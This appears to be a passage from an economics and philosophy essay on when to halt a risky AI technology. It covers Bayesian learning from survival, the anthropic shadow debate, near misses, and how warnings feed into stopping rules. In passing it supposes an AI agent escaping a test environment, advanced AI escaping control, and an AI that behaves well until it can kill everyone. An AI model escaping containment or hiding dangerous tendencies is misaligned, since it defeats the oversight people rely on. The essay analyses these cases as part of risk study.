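where m(T) is the expected hazard after T years of survival. For a gamma prior, m(T) is α/(β + T). To keep the starting hazard at Jones's 1 percent, set β = 100α. A smaller α then means a less certain planner.

With logarithmic utility and 10 percent growth, v rises as 6 + 0.1T and g/m(T) rises as 10 + 0.1T/α. They meet at

T = 40α/(α − 1) years, if α is greater than 1.

If α is 1 or less, v never catches up with g/m(T). But with risk aversion of 2, v grows exponentially, so it eventually overtakes g/m(T) for any gamma prior.

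| Belief about the hazard | Stopping date, log utility | Chance of extinction | Stopping date, risk aversion 2 | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| Gamma, α = 5 | 50 years | 38% | 4.6 years | 4.5% |
| Gamma, α = 2 | 80 years | 49% | 4.7 years | 4.6% |
| Gamma, α = 1 | None | Tends to 100% | 5.0 years | 4.7% |
| Gamma, α = 0.1 | None | Tends to 100% | 11.8 years | 7.5% |
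| Two-state example | None | Tends to 10% | None | Tends to 10% |

A planner who is less certain about the hazard runs the technology for longer and accepts a higher total risk. With logarithmic utility, this effect can be large enough to reverse a decision never to start. At a known hazard of 2 percent, Jones's planner never switches the AI on. If 2 percent is instead the average of a gamma prior with α = 0.5, any run longer than 24 years is better than not starting, and the longer the run, the better. With risk aversion of 2, the planner still never starts at an average hazard of 2 percent, even if α is as low as 0.1.

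### Is it good advice never to stop?

The case with logarithmic utility and α = 1 shows what goes wrong. Expected welfare, measured so that it is 6 at the start, is

10·(60 + T)/(100 + T).

This rises toward 10 as T grows, without reaching it. A run of 100 years gives 8, with an even chance of extinction. A run of 900 years gives 9.6, with a 90 percent chance of extinction and consumption for any survivors about 10³⁹ times today's. Postponing the stop always improves the plan, so no date is best. But this can't be good advice, because a planner who keeps postponing will certainly be killed eventually and never receive the final payoff, which in Jones's model arrives only after the AI has stopped.

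Logarithmic utility causes most of the problem because it has no upper limit, so enough consumption can always make up for a tiny chance of survival. Jones noticed a related problem with known risks. If AI could bring infinite consumption, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain annihilation, which Jones calls "unappealing". Jones uses a risk aversion of 2 in the later paper on safety spending.

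If utility has an upper limit, so does the total extinction risk the planner will accept, whatever the planner believes about the hazard. With risk aversion of 2, utility is 6 today on Jones's scale and can't exceed 7, so the planner would never accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14 percent, even for infinite consumption. With risk aversion of 3, utility can't exceed 6.5 and the limit on risk is about 8 percent.

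These limits depend on how rich people already are. Jones's starting value of 6 is for the United States, and Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. For someone with half the average American consumption and risk aversion of 2, the best running time is 11.5 years at a known hazard of 1 percent and 22.6 years under the gamma prior with α = 0.1. The highest risk they would accept is 29 percent.

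Running forever can still be the best plan when utility is bounded. In the two-state example, a planner with risk aversion of 2 never stops, because the total risk of 10 percent is below the 14 percent limit. Expected utility rises from 6 toward 0.9 × 7, or 6.3. With risk aversion of 3, a 10 percent risk is too much, and the best plan is to stop after 4.3 years. Never stopping may be reasonable if the planner has good grounds for thinking the technology is probably perfectly safe.

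If survival is the only evidence, it is hard to see how to justify choosing one prior over another. With logarithmic utility, the gamma prior with α = 2 leads to a stop after 80 years, and the one with α = 1 leads to no stop. Yet they imply similar chances of surviving 40 years, 69 and 71 percent respectively, so surviving that long would hardly help anyone choose between them. They differ mainly in how much probability they put on hazard rates very close to zero, the part of the prior that a record of survival takes longest to test.

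The assumption that the hazard stays constant matters even more, because AI would presumably change a great deal during Jones's 40 years of growth. If each new level of capability has its own hazard, unrelated to the last, and new levels arrive very quickly, the planner has no time to learn about any of them. The planner then returns to Jones's rule for a known hazard, with the average hazard as δ.

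Suppose that in the two-state example every new level has a fresh 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the planner never stops. If a new level arrives every year, running is worth about 40.6, nearly as little as with a known hazard of 1 percent. If a new level arrives every ten years, running is worth 45. Never stopping is better than halting at once only if each level lasts more than 28 years.

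## Does it weaken the evidence that only survivors can look back?

After 40 years without a catastrophe, the planner's expected hazard in the two-state example has fallen from 1 percent a year to 0.02 percent. But anyone who looks back will find a record without extinction, because extinction would have left nobody to look. If that means the record is not evidence about the hazard, the expected hazard should still be 1 percent. The anthropic shadow is the claim that survivors underestimate a danger because nobody is left to observe the cases where it struck.

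### The argument for a shadow

Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes partly by counting past events in the geological record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this count understates the risk of the worst events. A large enough event would have killed our ancestors or stopped humans from evolving, so anyone who examines the record must live on a planet that had no such event or where life happened to survive it. The histories of such planets contain fewer large events than nature produces on average.

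Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some period, and Q the chance that humans survive it if it does. A share 1 − P of all possible histories has no catastrophe, and a share PQ has one that people survive. Among the histories with survivors, the share that includes a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this share to get an overconfidence parameter, (1 − P + PQ)/Q. Their example is an eruption with a 50 percent chance of happening (P) and a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors (Q). The eruption occurs in 1 in 11 surviving histories, so its true chance is 5.5 times the frequency survivors would tend to find. As Q approaches zero, the parameter grows without limit. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on past frequencies for events certain to extinguish humanity. Ćirković had already defined the parameter in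 *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

They expect the bias when people estimate an uncertain, potentially lethal hazard mainly from traces on Earth. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. The bias is small for a collision with a passing star, because astronomers can count stars without relying on Earth's history.

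Ćirković and colleagues used the same reasoning to reject a well-known safety argument for particle colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays produce far more energetic collisions than any laboratory, and that the Earth and Moon have survived these for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a collision could destroy everything, we would find a record of survival no matter how likely destruction was.

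### What the factor of 5.5 measures

The formula starts from a known P and gives what survivors should expect to find in the record. A risk assessor instead knows the record and must infer P from it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, shows that the factor of 5.5 does not apply to that inference.

Suppose that n periods contain k eruptions, all of which people survived. The probability of that history is

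P^k · Q^k · (1 − P)^(n − k).

The factor Q^k does not depend on P, so it drops out when we compare values of P. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses. It is largest when P = k/n, so the observed frequency is still the best-supported estimate. Ćirković and colleagues give a formula of the same form for a series of disasters, although they draw the opposite conclusion from their single-disaster case.

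Suppose there were 10 eruptions in 110 periods, and Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 10 percent. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, and multiplying it by 5.5 would put P, the chance of an eruption in each period, at 1 in 2. If we take survival for granted, the number of eruptions favours the higher figure by about 840,000 to 1, because survivors would typically see only one eruption if P were 1 in 11. But survival through all 110 periods is about 3 × 10²⁴ times as likely if P is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. Together, the number of eruptions and the fact of survival favour 1 in 11 by more than 10¹⁸ to 1.

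Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test result without considering how common the disease is. The count of eruptions is like the test result, and survival supplies the base rate. If every eruption is fatal, the record contains none, and the formula becomes (1 − P)^n, which is the ordinary update on survival and supports values of P close to zero.

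### Before anyone existed, and on our own watch

It matters whether the people judging the danger existed before it could strike. An asteroid 50 million years ago could have kept humans from evolving, and nobody existed beforehand to judge the risk. With AI, a planner can write down a belief about the risk before the technology starts and revise it ten years later.

The usual analogy for dangers we have lived through ourselves is a firing squad, an example the philosopher John Leslie made famous. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. If each marksman who aims to kill misses one time in ten, the chance that all fifty miss by accident is 1 in 10⁵⁰, so the prisoner should strongly suspect that they meant to miss. He could instead reason that their missing needs no explanation, because otherwise he wouldn't be there to think about it, but most people find this absurd.

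One reply is that the prisoner can only observe his own survival. If he observes anything afterwards, the probability that he observes himself alive is 1, whatever the marksmen intended. That is true, but he also knew before the shots that he was about to face the squad, and that he was much more likely to survive if they meant to miss. A spectator, who would have seen either outcome, should conclude from his survival that they probably meant to miss. It would be strange if the prisoner had to disagree after hearing everything the spectator knows.

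Thomas develops this into an argument that also covers dangers from before anyone existed. Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions may end all life, and Jill lives on Mars, which is safe. Both know Earth's history. Jill could have found that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so the lack of such an eruption is ordinary evidence for her. Jack could not have found that, but he and Jill know the same facts about both planets and differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Since both exist whatever the eruption rate is, learning which of them you are is no evidence about that rate. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

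Some evidence is weaker because of how it was selected. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. A planner who watches AI from the start is in the second situation, because the planner picked this world before knowing whether it would survive.

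### Bounds designed to avoid the bias

Two attempts to estimate natural risks while allowing for the supposed bias show how much it could matter. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to estimate how often natural events destroy or sterilise whole planets. For most such events, they could look for signs of destruction in other planets and very old stars. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or find traces of it elsewhere.

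One estimate of the risk of vacuum decay uses the age of the Earth. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. To find when observers' planets should typically have formed, the estimate multiplies the rate at which habitable planets formed t years after the Big Bang by exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average time to a catastrophe. The unknown time that observers need to evolve doesn't affect the result, because it changes the expected number of observers by the same factor for every formation date. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to rule out any τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence, or below 1.1 billion years at 99.9 percent confidence.

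These limits also restore some of the reassurance about colliders. If nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, the yearly risk from colliders is below one in a trillion. Thomas points out that counting Earth's survival as evidence too would raise the 95 percent limit from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years, so even leaving it out changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

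*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the 200,000 years our species has existed. If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 87,000 a year, surviving that long would be about a tenth as likely as it would be at a rate near zero. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it would be about a millionth as likely. When the paper instead uses the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the 1 in 87,000 figure falls to 1 in 870,000.

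They then asked whether selection could have distorted these bounds. Early humans could not study their own past, so some of those 200,000 years may have had to pass before anyone could. They tried four models of how long a species takes to develop this ability. In the simplest, it arrives in one chance step. Even if that step is extremely slow on average, their upper bounds rise by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reach the step before dying out do so unusually early, so they find a short record when they look back. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year and a step that takes a million years on average, a typical observer appears after only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a hazard.

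The bias can become severe if the ability almost never arrives early, for example because it takes a great many steps in sequence. In the extreme case, a fixed-time model, the ability always takes τ years. If the extinction rate is μ, the likelihood of a record of t years is then exp(−μ(t − τ)) instead of exp(−μt), so the first τ years provide no evidence about μ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this model is implausible because evolution and culture involve a lot of chance. Thomas objects to the formula itself because it assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is also evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores the original exp(−μt).

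Neither bound covers dangers that people create, as both papers make clear. But the fixed-time model is useful for thinking about AI. People who could study AI's safety record existed before AI did, so τ is zero and the whole record counts as evidence.

### Two generations

Philosophers who study observation selection often rely on one of two principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you might have turned out to be. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

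Suppose there is one world with up to two generations of equal size. The first generation always exists and runs a new technology. If the technology is safe, the second generation exists for certain. If it is dangerous, the second generation exists with probability q. You find yourself in the second generation and ask how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

Under self-sampling, your chance of being in the second generation is one-half in a safe world. In a dangerous world it is q/2, because a second generation exists only with probability q. Finding yourself in the second generation therefore multiplies the odds of danger by q, which is the ordinary update on survival. Self-indication weighs each possible world by its number of observers. For each first-generation person, a safe world contains one second-generation observer and a dangerous world contains q on average, so the odds are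 again multiplied by q.

Self-sampling gives a different answer if there are many planets and the technology is equally dangerous on all of them. In a dangerous universe, there are q second generations on average for every first generation, so a randomly chosen observer is in a second generation with probability q/(1 + q). In a safe universe, the probability is one-half. Finding oneself in a second generation therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 2q/(1 + q), which is up to twice the ordinary factor of q.

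Survival gives no update only if we restrict the reference class to people alive after the danger. With many planets, such people exist whether the technology is dangerous or safe, and all of them are survivors, so the probability of finding yourself a survivor is 1 on either hypothesis. In a single world, we would also have to assume that a second generation is certain to exist even if the technology is dangerous, which contradicts the set-up.

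In the two-state example, the probability q that a dangerous technology leaves survivors is 37 percent after ten years and 1.8 percent after 40 years. The table applies each rule to the starting belief, a 10 percent probability of danger.

| How the survivor reasons | Odds of danger multiplied by | Probability of danger after 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | q | 3.9% | 0.2% |
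| Self-sampling, one world | q | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Self-sampling, many planets | 2q/(1 + q) | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Self-sampling, many planets, survivors only | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The third row assumes that the danger is common to every planet. If instead each planet's technology is dangerous or safe independently of the others, dangerous planets have fewer second-generation observers than safe ones, and a random second-generation observer applies the ordinary factor of q to their own planet. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* makes a similar distinction for doomsday arguments, which should make us more worried about dangers that affect civilisations everywhere but not about those that affect only ours. AI could pose either kind of danger. A flaw in one company's safety methods is local, while a tendency of any advanced AI to escape control would presumably affect other civilisations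 too.

The result in the third row also depends on the relative sizes of the two generations. If q is 10 percent and the generations are equal, the odds of danger fall to 18 percent of their starting value. If the second generation is nine times as large as the first, they fall only to 53 percent. If the first is nine times as large as the second, they fall to 11 percent, close to the ordinary 10 percent. This last case is the closest to ours, because the AI era so far accounts for a small part of all human life.

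Jessica Taylor, in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, does the calculation for the Cold War in a single world. Suppose a cold war carries either a 99 percent or a 10 percent risk of extinction, and both are equally likely beforehand. Survival is 90 times as likely at the lower risk, so survivors should put the probability of the higher risk at 1.1 percent under both self-sampling and self-indication. Taylor asks anyone who still believes in the anthropic shadow to spell out a theory of self-location that implies it and test that theory on other cases.

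Self-sampling can make survivors more pessimistic for a different reason, which is easy to confuse with the shadow. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) describes a world with equal chances of containing 100 billion people in total or 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under self-sampling, this is a million times as likely in the smaller world, so you should be almost certain that humanity will die out early. This is the Doomsday Argument. It depends on how early we are compared with everyone who might ever live, and it would apply even if humanity had never faced any danger.

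Self-indication blocks the argument, because it starts with a million-to-one preference for the larger world, and the two factors cancel. Thomas reaches the same result without treating existence as evidence. Thomas holds that people who know who they are and what time it is should match their beliefs to the known chances, so the 70 billionth person should still think the two outcomes equally likely. The same principle gives the ordinary factor of q in the two-generation case. Thomas admits that the principle has an awkward consequence if the universe may contain exact duplicates of us. Nobody can then be sure which copy they are, and the principle favours worlds with more duplicates.

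### A planner who refuses to update

How we treat survival also affects when to halt. In Jones's model with logarithmic utility and a Gamma(2, 200) prior, the best plan is to halt after 80 years. A planner who believes in the anthropic shadow and goes back to the original prior each time they reconsider will want, in year t, to run the technology for another 80 − 2t years.

| Year in which the planner reconsiders | Planned halting date |
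|---|---|
| 0 | Year 80 |
| 10 | Year 70 |
| 20 | Year 60 |
| 30 | Year 50 |
| 40 | Year 40 |

The planner starts out intending to run the technology for 80 years but halts it after 40. Nothing unexpected has happened, and the planner knew from the start that they would find a clean record if they survived. Halting in year 40 is worth 6.94 by the measure they used on the first day, while halting in year 80 is worth 7.14. A planner who foresaw this would want to commit at the start to running the technology for the full 80 years.

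Halting in year 40 lowers the chance of extinction from 49 percent to 31 percent, and someone who thinks extinction is worse than Jones's model allows may prefer it. But that view is a reason to place a higher value on survival from the start, not to ignore evidence later.

In *Anthropically Blind*, Christopher King turns this kind of inconsistency into a general argument against the shadow. He compares an agent who can die with one who instead becomes a ghost that can only do nothing, where each outcome has the same value in both cases. The best policy must be the same for both agents, because their choices have the same effects. But the ghost never stops observing, so it has no shadow to correct for, and its best policy uses ordinary updating. An agent who can die should therefore also plan to update in the ordinary way.

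King gives the example of a deadly coin that is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. The player dies the first time it lands on one. Before each toss, the player states the probability of a one and earns points for accuracy, which go to a friend whether or not the player survives. After seven zeros, a player who treats survival as no evidence still says 25 percent, while a player who updates says 1 in 258. If the player has to choose a rule before the game begins, the 25 percent answer scores about 30 points lower than the 1 in 258 answer, out of the 1,000 at stake in that round, averaged over all the ways the game could go.

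One of King's readers defended the shadow with a version of Russian roulette in which the player doesn't know how many chambers the revolver has. Everyone still playing has the same record of survival, so the record seems unable to help anyone decide what to do next. This is partly right, since a planner whose only evidence is survival gains nothing from being free to change the stopping date. But the best date already takes into account that a dangerous technology will probably not last until the later years, so a planner who ignores survival in year 40 departs from that plan.

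King's argument works best when the agent existed before the danger. King concedes that it is weaker for someone born after the Cold War, who could not have chosen a policy for it in advance. Still, it would be odd if the rules of evidence depended on when a person was born. This is hardly a problem for AI yet, because most people now alive were born before the technology could plausibly have killed them.

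Under Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, survivors choose the policy that is best for everyone in their position, instead of working out what to believe. The best policy then depends on what they value. Suppose that on many planets sharing the same hazard, second-generation planners can each make a choice that raises or lowers the welfare of their own generation. If they care about total welfare, the dangerous case counts for q times as much as the safe case, because only a share q of the planets still has anyone to affect. If they care about average welfare across everyone who ever lives, it counts for 2q/(1 + q) times as much, because each person has more weight in the average when there are fewer people. In this example, both kinds of planner take survival into account, the first by acting on the self-indication factor and the second by acting on the self-sampling factor.

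The anthropic shadow is most defensible when many worlds exist and our evidence is only that somebody survived. Bradley, in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, uses an urn to show that what we can infer from evidence depends on how we obtained it. If every ball has the same chance of coming out, drawing a small one suggests that the urn contains many small balls, but if only small balls can get out, the draw shows only that it contains at least one. In a universe with enough planets, somebody will survive almost any danger, so learning only that somebody survived tells us very little about how dangerous the technology is. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the ordinary update for a single world but treats the case of many worlds as less clear.

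But we know that this particular planet survived, not just that some planet did, and we could have picked it out before the danger began. Anyone who sets that knowledge aside needs a reason to think we were bound to find ourselves on a surviving planet. That idea has some appeal for dangers that could have prevented our evolution, though Thomas's argument counts against it. It has much less appeal for dangers from a technology that starts when the people at risk are already alive.

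### What survivors can learn from near misses

Extinction leaves no survivors to count it, but survivors can count the times it nearly happened. Suppose dangerous incidents happen at a rate a per year, and each is fatal to humanity with probability b. The hazard rate is then a·b. The probability of seeing k non-fatal incidents and no fatal one in T years is proportional to

a^k · exp(−aT) · (1 − b)^k.

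The part that depends on a is the same as if no incident could be fatal, so survivors can estimate the incident rate from their count without correcting for selection. We learn about b, the chance that an incident is fatal, from the factor (1 − b)^k. If there have been no incidents, we learn nothing about b, as Ćirković and colleagues also note. The more incidents people survive, the less likely it is that most incidents are fatal.

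These two lessons partly cancel. If we start with flat priors, so that all incident rates are equally likely and so are all values of b between 0 and 1, the expected hazard is (k + 1)/((k + 2)·T). The table compares this with a case where we already know that each incident has a 10 percent chance of being fatal.

| Near misses in 40 years | Expected hazard, deadliness unknown | Expected hazard, each incident 10% fatal |
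|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% a year | 0.25% a year |
| 1 | 1.67% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.75% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 25% |

If we don't know how close the incidents came to disaster, a hundred of them only double the expected hazard compared with none, whereas if we do know, each one raises it by the same amount. So investigating how close an incident came to disaster is usually more useful than recording more incidents. The bottom right figure rests on an unlikely case, since the chance of surviving 100 incidents that are each 10 percent fatal is about 1 in 38,000. After surviving that many, we should suspect that they were much less dangerous than we thought.

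A long run of lucky escapes may also have a common cause. King argues that if unlikely accidents kept preventing a disaster, we should suspect that something was causing them, and each further escape would give us more reason to rely on it. This contradicts some writers' suggestion that if the Large Hadron Collider broke down every time anyone tried to switch it on, that would show it to be deadly, since only worlds where it failed would have survivors. For a real technology, the common cause might be a safeguard that works better than anyone realised. Ten near misses that the same safeguard stopped are some evidence that it works, and a much better guide to the next near miss than ten that ended harmlessly for unrelated reasons.

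Disasters that kill many people without killing everyone are especially informative, because selection removes few of them from the record. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with applying this to nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuild, so if such wars were very likely, most people would find one in their past. We find none in ours, which is evidence that such wars are not very likely, and selection can't account for their absence. The same test should work for AI if the failures that could kill everyone would more often kill only thousands or millions. It would fail for an AI that behaves well until it is able to kill everyone, because that danger would produce no smaller disasters beforehand.

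## How much is a non-fatal warning worth?

Survival alone never gives a planner a reason to halt, because the only event that would reveal the danger would leave nobody alive to act on it. But if a dangerous technology sometimes causes a non-fatal event first, that warning can give the planner good reason to stop while there is still time.

### A warning that proves the danger

Suppose in the two-state example a dangerous technology produces warnings at a rate of 30 percent a year, on top of its 10 percent hazard, and a safe technology never produces any. The first warning proves the technology is dangerous. The planner should halt at once, since halting is worth 50 and running a dangerous technology forever is worth only 10.

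Until a warning comes, the planner keeps running the technology. A dangerous technology yields 1.2 a year until it either kills everyone or produces a warning, which leaves the planner with a halted world worth 50. Its value is therefore

(1.2 + 0.3 × 50)/(0.02 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 38.6.

A safe technology is still worth 60, so at a 10 percent probability of danger the plan is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 38.6, or 57.9. Never halting is worth 55, so the warnings add 2.9, about 70 percent of what the planner would gain by learning the truth on the first day. All of this gain comes from halting, because a planner who saw every warning and carried on would still get 55.

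A dangerous technology causes an average of three warnings for every extinction, so there is a 25 percent chance that extinction comes before any warning. The warnings reduce the overall chance of extinction from 10 percent to 2.5 percent.

| Yearly rate of warnings if dangerous | Chance it kills before it warns | Value of running until a warning | Highest probability of danger at which running pays |
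|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55.0 | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 56.8 | 31% |
| 30% | 25% | 57.9 | 47% |
| 100% | 9% | 58.6 | 70% |

The last column rises steeply, so a planner who expects warnings should be willing to try technologies that look much more dangerous. Even so, the total extinction risk the planner accepts falls from 20 percent at the 20 percent cut-off without warnings to about 12 percent at the 47 percent cut-off.

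Quiet years also become stronger evidence of safety. Each year with neither a warning nor a catastrophe multiplies the odds of danger by exp(−0.4), instead of the exp(−0.1) for survival alone. Ten such years lower the probability of danger to 0.2 percent, the same as 40 years of survival alone.

### Warnings that may be false alarms

Most real warnings are ambiguous. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the cause may be a dangerous tendency or a badly built test. Suppose that safe technologies also produce warnings, at 10 percent a year. A warning is then three times as likely from a dangerous technology as from a safe one, so it triples the odds of danger. After t years of survival with n warnings,

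odds of danger = (1/9) × 3ⁿ × exp(−0.3t).

In the exponent, 0.1 comes from survival and 0.2 from the difference between the two warning rates. *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes* (Peskir and Shiryaev, 2000) gives the general rule for warnings. If the two possible rates are λ₁ and λ₀, each warning multiplies the odds of λ₁ against λ₀ by λ₁/λ₀, and the passage of t years multiplies them by exp(−(λ₁ − λ₀)t).

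A quiet year multiplies the odds by about 0.74, so it takes 3.7 quiet years to cancel one warning. The belief drifts down slowly and jumps up suddenly, as in this example:

| Time | Event | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10% |
| Just before year 3 | Three quiet years | 4% |
| Year 3 | First warning | 12% |
| Year 3.5 | Second warning | 26% |
| Year 4 | Third warning | 47% |

The planner should halt when the probability of danger exceeds 31 percent. To find this cut-off, suppose the planner's belief is exactly there, and the planner will run the technology until a warning pushes the belief higher. That plan is worth 56.5 if the technology is safe and 35.5 if it is dangerous. Its expected value equals 50, the value of halting, when the probability of danger is 31 percent.

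If the planner starts with a belief of 10 percent, no single warning is enough to justify halting, because even one on the first day raises the probability only to 25 percent. The planner should halt after two warnings in the first 2.7 years, three in the first 6.3 years, or four in the first ten. In the example above, the planner should halt at the third warning.

| Rule | Value | Chance of extinction | Chance of halting a safe technology |
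|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first warning | 50.4 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Halt at the second warning, whenever it comes | 50.8 | 4.4% | 100% |
| Ignore all warnings | 55.0 | 10% | 0% |
| Halt when the probability of danger passes 31% | 55.7 | 6.6% | 6% |

Halting at the first warning is hardly better than never starting, because even a safe technology produces a warning after ten years on average. Ignoring warnings is much better, and the best rule improves on that by only 0.7, a quarter of what unambiguous warnings would add. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than losing 50 units of welfare would halt sooner, and might accept more false alarms to reduce the 6.6 percent.

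Peskir and Shiryaev study an observer who incurs a loss for every moment of watching and must eventually decide which of two rates is true. In one of their examples, the rates are 1 and 5, and either mistake is as bad as two units of watching time. The observer should accept the higher rate once its probability reaches about 70 percent, and the lower rate once that probability falls to about 22 percent. If the two rates differed by less than 1, watching would not be worthwhile. Our planner needs only the upper threshold, because running the technology provides both evidence and benefits, so there is no reason to stop watching when the evidence favors the lower rate.

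### Keller and Rady's model of breakdowns

In the full version of Keller and Rady's model, each of N players chooses between a safe machine, which costs s per year, and a risky one, which breaks down at an unknown rate. This rate is the same for all players: λ₁ if the risky machine is bad and λ₀ if it is good. Each breakdown costs h on average. The risky machine is cheaper to run than the safe one if it is good and more expensive if it is bad. Players see one another's choices and breakdowns.

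Let p be the probability that the risky machine is bad, and K the number of players using it. While nothing breaks,

dp/dt = −K(λ₁ − λ₀)·p(1 − p),

and at a breakdown p jumps up to λ₁p/(λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)). If good machines never break down, λ₀ is zero and the first breakdown settles the question. The earlier cut-off for a single player then extends to N players who cooperate. They should use the risky machine as long as p is below

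(r + Nλ₁)·s / ((rh + Ns)·λ₁).

Keller and Rady illustrate the model with r = 1, s = 2, h = 8 and λ₁ = 1. A player who ignores the future stops at 25 percent, a single far-sighted player at 40 percent, and two cooperating players at 50 percent. The cooperating players' threshold is higher because two machines produce evidence twice as fast and both players can use all of it.

If good machines also fail occasionally, the cut-off has no such formula, but Keller and Rady prove that it is higher than it would be if the players had to give up at the first breakdown. A player who is confident enough can keep going after one breakdown and wait for more evidence.

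### Why the value has a kink

In the two-state example with unambiguous warnings, the best plan is worth 60 − 21.4p when p, the probability of danger, is below 47 percent, and 50 when it is above. Economists often find the best stopping point by looking for where the value of continuing and the value of stopping have the same slope, a condition they call smooth pasting. That condition can't hold here because one line slopes down and the other is flat, which gives the graph a sharp corner at the cut-off. Keller and Rady instead find the cut-off from the values alone, as the point where the two lines cross.

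The corner arises because the belief drifts downward during quiet time. Above the cut-off, running briefly can't change the decision, because a quiet moment leaves the belief slightly lower but still above the cut-off, and a warning raises it. Below the cut-off, each quiet moment moves the belief further from the point where the planner would halt. Just below 47 percent, a year of running gains 0.2 and carries an expected loss from extinction of 2.3, and the growing confidence during quiet time makes up the difference of 2.1. Just above 47 percent, the benefit from growing confidence is zero.

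When only good news can arrive, the belief drifts toward the stopping point. The value of continuing therefore falls gradually to the value of stopping, and the two values have the same slope there.

### Several parties learning from one another

Players who act separately have a reason to let others take the risk, because they learn just as much from someone else's machine. This free-riding reduces experimentation. An encouragement effect works in the other direction. A player who runs their machine for a while without a breakdown makes the others more optimistic, and they may then start running theirs.

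With Keller and Rady's numbers, two players who behave alike both use the risky machine fully if the probability that it is bad is below 33 percent, part of the time if it is between 33 and about 46 percent, and not at all above that. Their cutoff of about 46 percent is higher than a single player's, which is 40 percent, but lower than the 50 percent that would be best for them jointly.

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, explain why good news works differently. If one success, and nothing else, can settle the question, a player who experiments without success makes everyone more pessimistic, which gives the others no reason to join in. Experimentation therefore stops at the same belief however many players there are.

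Free-riding can have odd effects in this model. Keller and Rady find that when two players take turns experimenting, the one who waits while the danger looks greatest can end up worse off than the one who goes first, because the waiting player must take over later. They also find that fairly pessimistic players would sometimes refuse free but weak evidence, because it would change what the others do.

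Threats may reduce the free-riding. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019), everyone stops experimenting for good if anyone shirks, and under some kinds of news this threat is enough to make each player do their share. Hörner and Skrzypacz, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that the threat also works when news is bad, but the framework in the 2019 version does not cover Keller and Rady's breakdown model.

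### How breakdowns differ from extinction

In Keller and Rady's model, the same event does the damage and provides the evidence. With a technology that can kill everyone, a warning may do no damage, and extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. Their formula still works if warnings are unambiguous. A dangerous technology causes fatal and non-fatal events at a combined rate of 40 percent a year, and the first event is fatal a quarter of the time, so the average loss from it is 50/4, or 12.5. Putting λ₁ = 0.4, h = 12.5, s = 0.2, r = 0.02 and N = 1 into the formula gives a cut-off of 47 percent, as before.

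The formula doesn't hold when warnings are ambiguous. Players in the model can survive a series of damaging breakdowns and decide slowly, but a fatal event ends the series.

The case of several players is even less like AI. When one airline has a battery fire, its rivals are unharmed and learn from it, and a rival that has gone back to the old batteries is safe. If one company's AI killed everyone, that would include the people at companies that had already halted. A company therefore can't protect itself by letting others experiment first, and two companies running dangerous systems double the danger as well as the rate of learning.

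### Judging and acting on warnings

The calculations so far treat all warnings alike, and Keller and Rady also assume that the size of a breakdown carries no information. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) drops this assumption, so a large event can be bad news and a small one good news. A planner who can tell serious warnings from trivial ones loses less to false alarms.

Nuclear engineers grade events by how close they came to disaster. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes how analysts put an event into a model of the whole plant and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core. Suppose that chance is normally 1 in 100,000 a year, and a broken backup generator raises it to 1 in 1,000 a year for 36 days. The fault then added about 1 in 10,000 to the probability of core damage, even if no damage occurred. This method needs a model of how failures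 combine to cause the disaster, and AI researchers have no agreed model for extinction.

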